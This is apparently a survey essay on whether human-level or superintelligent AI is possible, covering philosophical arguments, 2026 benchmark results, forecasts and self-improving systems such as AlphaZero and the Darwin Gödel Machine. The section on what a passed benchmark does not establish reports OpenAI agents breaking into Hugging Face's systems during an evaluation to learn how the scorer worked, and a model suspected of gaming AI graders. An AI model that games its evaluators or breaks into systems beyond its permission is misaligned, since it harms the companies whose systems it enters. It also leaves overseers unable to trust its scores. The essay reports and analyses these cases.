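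Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D changes its meaning during the proof. It begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but the reduction works only if D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. These include distributions whose labels come from a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A method could fail on those and still learn human behaviour, which is highly structured (a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example). If AI-by-Learning means learning from every such distribution, the theorem holds, but it then shows only that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

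Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. The mathematics is unchanged if we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. The proof would even imply that sorting pictures into dark and bright ones is intractable. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a similar gap between the worst case and ordinary cases. Deciding whether any weights make a network with only two hidden units classify every example correctly is NP-complete, but this doesn't imply that every network people want to train is hard to train.

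Children are another reason to doubt the proof. A child learns to behave like the people around it from a limited sample of their behaviour, presumably because evolution gave it a brain suited to the task. Guerzhoy calls this kind of advantage inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method has a suitable bias for it. Alternatively, someone might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones. But it is far from obvious that people can do this in their heads, and if they use pen and paper, the learner can learn from their written working too.

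Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and one of their main aims was to refute the claim that it is. They also maintain that existing systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations, so anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Without the theorem, this is a prediction that needs evidence. Even a repaired theorem would only be about imitating people from samples of their behaviour. It wouldn't cover a Go program, which can beat every human without choosing the moves a human would choose, or brain emulation, which starts from a scan.

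### Whether skilled conduct can have a formal model

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people do not work by following rules. An experienced driver slows down near a school on a wet afternoon without consulting any rule. If we wrote a rule for her, we would need further rules for when it applies, and more rules for when those apply. Dreyfus concluded that programs made of explicit facts and rules would not reach ordinary human competence, which he thought depends on having a body, needs and a shared culture.

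Language models suggest that Dreyfus was largely right about rules but that his conclusion doesn't extend to all programs. Each step they compute is formal, since it is arithmetic on weights, but it doesn't have to correspond to a rule that a skilled person follows. His later doubt that neural networks would generalise as people do without human-like bodies and needs is reasonable but isn't a proof.

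Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, aim their argument at learning systems too. They are materialists, so it doesn't depend on a nonphysical mind. It has roughly these steps:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if people can obtain an adequate mathematical model of that system.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, which keeps evolving, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states.
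3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They support the third step with ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel cases. Their example of a non-ergodic process, borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But the long-run growth factor for a player who keeps playing is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the median player has about 50 cents.

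A model's low error on its training examples predicts its later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings never provide a fixed distribution, so success in training doesn't guarantee success in new situations.

They are right about the guarantee, but its absence doesn't make success impossible. They hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, so by their account at least one physical system succeeds without a guarantee. Their gamble also has an exact model, which a computer could easily use to work out that nobody should keep playing. They warn correctly that real complex systems are not so simple, but this means that non-ergodicity alone is not the obstacle.

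Some defenders of AI cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Others cite the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture and that nobody could measure the initial state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a strong objection to simulating every particle, but Chalmers's emulation argument doesn't require that.

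They also object that an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict an open environment. But a person also has only one history, and that doesn't make the person less intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith discount the evidence from recent systems because many tests are flawed. The best reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the test after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and also found that models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Flaws such as tests that reject correct answers lower scores, while memorised answers inflate them. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released in 2025, but Landgrebe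 and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are harder as well as less exposed to memorisation.

Landgrebe and Smith also concede that models still show measurable ability on tests that resist memorisation, and that language models are very effective at software work if people carefully review the output. This is evidence that a machine can do much skilled work without a complete model of the people who normally do it, but not that it would stay reliable, unsupervised, in circumstances unlike its training, which they deny is possible. They accept that flawed tests cannot prove their thesis. But they predict that models will fail on token sequences absent from their training material, and that continually renewed tests will reveal this, so good results on such tests would count against that thesis.

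### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this man, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

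Whether or not Searle is right, his argument sets no limit on ability, because it assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's. Suppose the room correctly answers questions about unsolved problems in physics that no living physicist could answer. If Searle is right, nothing in the room understands physics, but the room still outperforms every physicist, which is all that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires in that field. Searle's conclusion would matter more for Kantian autonomy, because Kant's rational agent acts on its own idea of a law, and a system that understood nothing could not have such an idea.

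## How widely AI systems now match or exceed people

Bostrom defines superintelligence only by what a system can do, so researchers can look for it by comparing AI systems with people field by field. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the newest systems, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the best-documented results are for an older model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

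### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote the hardest ones, Tier 4, to resemble short research projects, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between the two tests, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections may explain a little of the rise, but not most of it.

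Original research is harder than solving problems that others have already solved. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He adds that Anthropic has since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but a computer can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Their confirmation therefore matters more than a commentator's report. If they confirm the proof, an AI system will have helped settle a question that the best mathematicians had been unable to answer.

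ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something new. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, puts an agent into small games without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts this with the foundation's two earlier tests, which required no interaction. People can solve all the games. The score depends on both the share of games an agent finishes and how many actions it uses compared with people.

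The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize also recorded a score of 99.9% for the same model, and OpenAI highlighted that figure in its announcement, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. Even a capable model wastes moves if it forgets what it has already tried. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to manage the model's memory. The lower score is therefore the fair one for comparing models, but the higher one is better evidence of what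 the model can do with software built for it.

### Long software tasks

Most jobs involve longer tasks than the short questions in many tests, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve for each model to show how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

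Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the tasks in the set. For many of the long tasks, METR had also estimated rather than measured how long people would take. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

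Success half the time is a low standard for most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of only about four hours. METR's curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 4 hours, *k* is 1. The same curve then reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes. Real results needn't follow the curve so closely, but a model with a horizon of two working days is clearly no substitute for an employee who can be trusted with two days' work. The two horizons can also grow at different rates. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* (2026) noticed that Opus 4.6 was far above the earlier trend at 50% but roughly on it at 80%, and some suspected noise in the 50% figure.

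Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. This trend is more reliable than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

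Doublings may not represent equal progress, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's horizons are also far longer than those companies find in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. Naam calculates horizons at 80% reliability of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from whose working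 speed is used to measure the tasks, since an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind. But Naam finds gaps of more than thirtyfold between the company data and horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, so real work must also be harder in some other way.

### Persuasion

Bostrom counted social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel, and researchers can measure one of these skills, persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence, though only about persuasion, because the human competitors were experts and a donation is a more convincing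 sign of persuasion than a questionnaire answer.

The newest models can be poor at understanding what people want, which is also part of having good social skills. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. A human assistant who regularly misunderstood instructions would soon lose the job, however skilled they were. Mowshowitz bases his report on his own judgement and users' reactions, not on a controlled test.

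### Where the systems fall behind

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate, so even a perfect score would not show ability across all domains. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

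Results on using a computer depend heavily on the test. According to Anthropic's own figures, collected by TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests operating ordinary computer programs, but 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating business tasks. Consistency is another weakness. On a test that requires models to find and use figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got each of the remaining questions wrong at least once, so a person would need to check all its work.

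Open-ended work is harder still for AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer tasks and tasks that require more judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a way to grade the model's work. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

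This can't be the whole explanation. Code is relatively easy to test, yet OpenAI's agents succeed at only 25% of tasks that involve writing the code that runs finished models. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 69% of those that involve communication, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

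There is less evidence of general ability in physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But this is one job in a place designed for it, whereas a plumber has to deal with different pipes in every house. Poor physical skill would not by itself disqualify a superintelligence, since the definition covers cognitive fields, but it would limit what the system could do without human help.

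### What a passed benchmark does not establish

A system can pass a test without doing the work that the test is supposed to represent. METR's *Notes* (2026) describes a study of AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests for real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. OpenAI separately found flawed and memorised items in the same benchmark, but the rejected fixes in this study had passed valid tests.

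Systems also cheat. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in a milder way, by producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. Such cheating may take considerable ability, but it makes the score a poor measure of the ability being tested.

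Even a score obtained honestly has no natural unit. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, but that doesn't make it 30% more capable than a model that scores 50. Gaining the last few points on a test might take a major advance or none at all. People also draw conclusions about fields that a test doesn't cover. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share METR's software results as a sign that AI may soon replace knowledge workers in general.

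### When human-level AI might arrive

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. It asked about a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both groups answered in spring 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and the Institute has warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

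In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first milestone requires one system that can pass a type of Turing test, do well at school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn an old Atari game. The second also requires the system to assemble a model car with robotic equipment, which may explain some of the four-year gap. Neither milestone requires the system to outperform professionals in every office job.

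The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts much earlier dates for narrower milestones. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group at first predicted the date from METR's time horizons, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

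By November the group was more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is now progressing prompted this change, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

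A company could replace its AI researchers with AI before any system surpassed the best accountants and lawyers, so forecasts for the two events can have different dates without contradicting each other. But a gap of more than twenty years would be surprising, so the experts and the AI Futures Project must also disagree about how much further AI systems will improve once they can do AI research, or about how well skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

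Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and handling things. In 2023 he also argued that if each token has a probability *e* of making an answer wrong, and the model can't correct its errors, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per token, fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would be correct.

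The mathematics is right, but it assumes that models can't recover from mistakes, and recent models often notice and correct mistakes in their working. The argument about text is stronger, since success at mathematics is little evidence that a machine could cope in an unfamiliar kitchen. But that argument applies to only one method, and LeCun thinks machines could reach human-level intelligence by another, learning to predict how the world responds to their actions.

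### Whether any system is superintelligent

No system known in November 2026 meets Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be vastly better than the best people in practically every field. The best models may already surpass nearly everyone at some mathematics and some forms of persuasion, but in some fields they are worse than ordinary professionals. Noam Brown of OpenAI claims only that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Whether any model counts as human-level AI depends on whom it is compared with. A model may well beat the median person at most written tasks, but results on long and open-ended work suggest that none yet matches a capable professional at every kind of task.

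To show that a system was superintelligent, evaluators would need to test it on new tasks from a wide range of fields, including some that its developer had not chosen. It would have to outperform the best people by a wide margin in almost every field, with those people given their usual tools and enough time. For open-ended work, such as legal strategy or designing experiments, expert judges should not know which answers came from the machine, and someone should check years later whether its advice turned out well.

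Genewein and colleagues' stricter definition requires a comparison with large groups of experts, which would be too expensive to run often. Solutions to problems that whole fields had been stuck on for decades would be more practical evidence. One such success in mathematics would not be enough, but similar successes in medicine, engineering and economics would be hard to explain unless the system met the definition.

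## Intelligence from search and learning instead of human design

People designed the training methods behind all of these systems, but natural selection produced human reason without a designer. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Over about four billion years, this process produced humans, who can prove theorems. This matters for machines because, if intelligence always needed a designer, they might never get far beyond what their designers understood.

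### What evolution shows

Evolution shows that an undirected process can produce human-level reason, even if its success took extraordinary luck. (Whether a reasoner's origin affects its autonomy is a separate question.) Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec go further and argue that engineers can probably produce human-level AI before long, since a blind process produced human intelligence. Their argument is much weaker if evolution succeeded only through extraordinary luck.

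*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two scenarios. Human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life in the first, and on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them in the second. In both, everyone who evolved and can consider the matter lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, our existence seems to be no evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

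Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find that you exist. The Self-Indication Assumption favours hypotheses under which more observers exist, so it implies that tails is 100 times as likely as heads. By the same reasoning, you should be almost certain that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be vastly more observers like us. But the assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does, which is hard to accept.

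The main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is to reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. The coin then stays at even odds, and our existence doesn't favour either scenario. Traits that evolved more than once still count as evidence, because our existence didn't require the second occurrence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved complex memory and tool use separately from us, and so have crows. This suggests that it isn't very hard to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. It tells us much less about how hard it is to evolve a nervous system, which the common ancestor already had, or to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should make human-level AI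 seem more feasible, but that human intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve.

Even if evolution wasn't lucky to produce intelligence, repeating it on a computer would take an enormous amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small animals, over a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would need 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons have to be. The best supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶.

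In a 2020 report on biological anchors for AI forecasts, Ajeya Cotra estimated evolution's total computation at about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplied roughly 10²⁵ operations per second, across all animals, by the number of seconds in a billion years. Her estimate is towards the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which works out to about 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ operations in total. Epoch AI put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times larger.

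These figures are for a very wasteful method. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as immune systems, and greater intelligence often wasn't worth the extra energy and slower maturation it required. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers might reduce the figures by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding such waste, but had no good way to say which. Neural network training already avoids much of this waste. Mutations are random, and an animal's whole life provides little more information about their value than the number of offspring it left, whereas training finds a helpful direction of change for every weight. The evolutionary argument can't show whether these reductions are large enough, so the better evidence is what such systems have found without human guidance.

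### AlphaZero and self-play

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It had the rules of each game but no human games and no advice on strategy. Its network takes in a position and produces two outputs, a probability *p* for each possible move and a prediction *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. The program then repeats these steps:

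1. Before each move, it searches through several hundred continuations, mostly of moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried.
2. The search produces improved move probabilities, π, and the program uses them to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result, *z*.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that discourages very large weights.

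The first part of the formula trains the network to predict the winner more accurately. The second trains it to favor, before searching, the moves it would favor after searching. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves again. The program always plays against itself, so its opponent is never far too strong or too weak to learn from.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. The four-hour figure is a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the training games, and a full training run for chess took 44 million games. But AlphaZero learned without examples of human play, and grandmasters later studied its games for new ideas.

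Games suit this method unusually well because the program can play millions of them safely and the rules determine the exact result of each one. Most useful work can't be practiced safely at that scale or scored that exactly.

### Absolute Zero sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play from games to reasoning. One language model both sets and solves problems about short programs, and a Python interpreter, the ordinary software that runs such programs, checks the answers.

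For example, a program might double a number and add three. The model may get the program and the input 5, and have to find the output, 13. It may get the program and the output 21, and have to find an input that produces it, 9. Or it may get only two examples, that 1 gives 5 and 4 gives 11, and have to write the program. In each case the interpreter can confirm the answer without a human answer key.

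The model also earns a reward for setting problems that are difficult but solvable. If it solves a problem in a fraction *s* of its attempts, it earns 1 − *s* for having set it, or nothing if it never solves it. A problem it solves a quarter of the time, for example, earns 0.75. This steers the model towards harder problems as it improves.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard mathematics and programming tests. This was slightly higher than the scores of similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The mathematics scores rose more than the programming scores, although the model practiced only on code.

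However, the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code before it generated its first problem. Some of the gain may come from making better use of that knowledge, so Absolute Zero is weaker evidence than AlphaZero that a machine can start from nothing. Oddly, a different base model once produced reasoning that described the aim as outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans. Nobody had asked for that, though the idea is fairly common in the human writing used to train such models.

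### Machines that rewrite their own programs

AlphaZero and Absolute Zero change a network's weights but not their own learning procedure. Genewein and colleagues compare changes to an AI system's code and blueprints with genetic evolution, and distinguish them from improvement through better data or many agents dividing up the work. A system that can edit its own code could, in principle, improve its own learning procedure.

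The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the purest version, the Gödel machine, in 2003. One process works on the machine's task while another searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the current program, the environment and a formula for the reward the machine is to maximise. As soon as the machine finds such a proof, it switches to the new program.

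The proof searcher is part of the program, so the machine can replace that too. It doesn't need a further procedure to check changes to the searcher, or another to check that procedure, because the theorem already covers the consequences of every later change. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as all the higher levels collapsing into one. The machine could even rewrite its reward formula, but only after proving that this would serve the formula it already had.

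The Gödel machine remains a theoretical design because the proofs it requires are nearly impossible to find. Gödel's theorem implies that some helpful changes may have no proof. The practical problem is much worse, because nobody can write exact axioms for an environment like a software company, or prove that an edit will make a language model better at fixing bugs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the program that gives the model its tools. Each round goes as follows:

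1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at coding problems and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own program to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

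Weaker agents can be worth keeping because, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out, the best current agent will not necessarily produce the strongest descendants. A change that makes an agent weaker at first can make a much better change possible later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%, figures that *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) also gives. On Polyglot, a test with problems in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found better ways to view and edit files, and had started producing several solutions and picking the best. The flaws in SWE-bench make either of its scores hard to interpret alone, but the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, so the rise must come from changes to the program around it. The rise therefore shows only that the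 system built better tools for an existing intelligence.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, and the results were worse. This is some evidence that the agents were getting better at improving agents, which is what makes self-improvement recursive.

### Systems that improve the training of AI models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works on almost any program that a computer can score. People mark the sections that may change and write a second program that scores the result. AlphaEvolve prompts its Gemini language models for an edit, giving them some earlier versions with their scores. It then runs the edited program and stores it with its score for later rounds.

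AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. It also improved some of the infrastructure that Google uses to train its models. Its new scheduling rule recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and its faster code for one heavily used calculation reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

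AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so here an AI system is speeding up the production of its successor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, call the gains moderate and note that each round of improvement takes months. A 1% saving in training time also doesn't make the next model 1% more intelligent. Whether such gains could compound is a question about growth rates.

AlphaEvolve edited pieces of the training software. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) let AI agents run the whole of a model's post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. The agents trained a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with 30 billion weights to do well in a public contest on logic puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden rule.

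In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same software, which engineers had checked. One ran it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different type of change, such as a new mixture of training data, then ran the training and tested the result. Another agent summarised the findings, and a final one rewrote the search policy, which set out what the next eight should try. Shi and colleagues had first given the agents specialised roles, like those in a human research team, but errors built up as the agents worked from each other's unfinished results.

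The contest score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The best human entry had 0.87, and the system came 8th of about 4,000. In the third round, it ran into a problem that human researchers know well, when its internal test score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93 but its contest score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The internal score rose mostly because the agents had found out how to train the model on equation puzzles, its apparent weakness. In the last round, the system therefore looked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the contest score. The internal score fell to 0.89, and the contest score reached its highest value.

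Shi and colleagues are a little generous in calling this reversal a genuine discovery on the grounds that the system changed what it counted as evidence. People had already told the agent that set the search policy, in fixed rules, that the contest score was authoritative and that it should watch the gap between the two scores. Working out what to do about the gap was still useful research. The contest result is also less convincing because the system looked at the public leaderboard between rounds and could have adapted to it. Shi and colleagues ran only one campaign with a human score for comparison.

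The improved model never replaced the agents that had trained it, so in that respect the experiment was less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine. However, what it changed was much closer to how companies build their best models.

### What people still decided

| System | What it changed | Goal | Evaluator | Starting model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | A network's weights | Win the game | The rules of the game | Human-designed network with random weights | Chosen by people |
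| Absolute Zero | A model's weights and its practice problems | Solve three types of coding problem | Python interpreter | Model pretrained on human text and code | Chosen by people |
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Any part of its program | Initial reward formula | Proof from given axioms | Initial program | Fixed and described in the axioms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | Solve coding problems | SWE-bench or Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unchanged | Chosen by people |
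| AlphaEvolve | Marked sections of programs | Set separately for each task | Scoring program for each task | Gemini models, unchanged during a run | Mostly fixed, but it suggested a simpler circuit for a future chip |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training data, training settings, a model's weights and the search policy | Solve logic puzzles | The contest's scoring | Nemotron, 30 billion weights | Chosen by people |

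In every case, people supplied the goal and the evaluator that judges which results are better. *G-CAST* (2026) observes that systems like A-Evolve-Training optimise a predefined objective, so they never have to determine whether it is still the right one. Everyday work in AI laboratories seems much the same, since people there still decide which part of the code an AI should improve (Der Spiegel, 2026).

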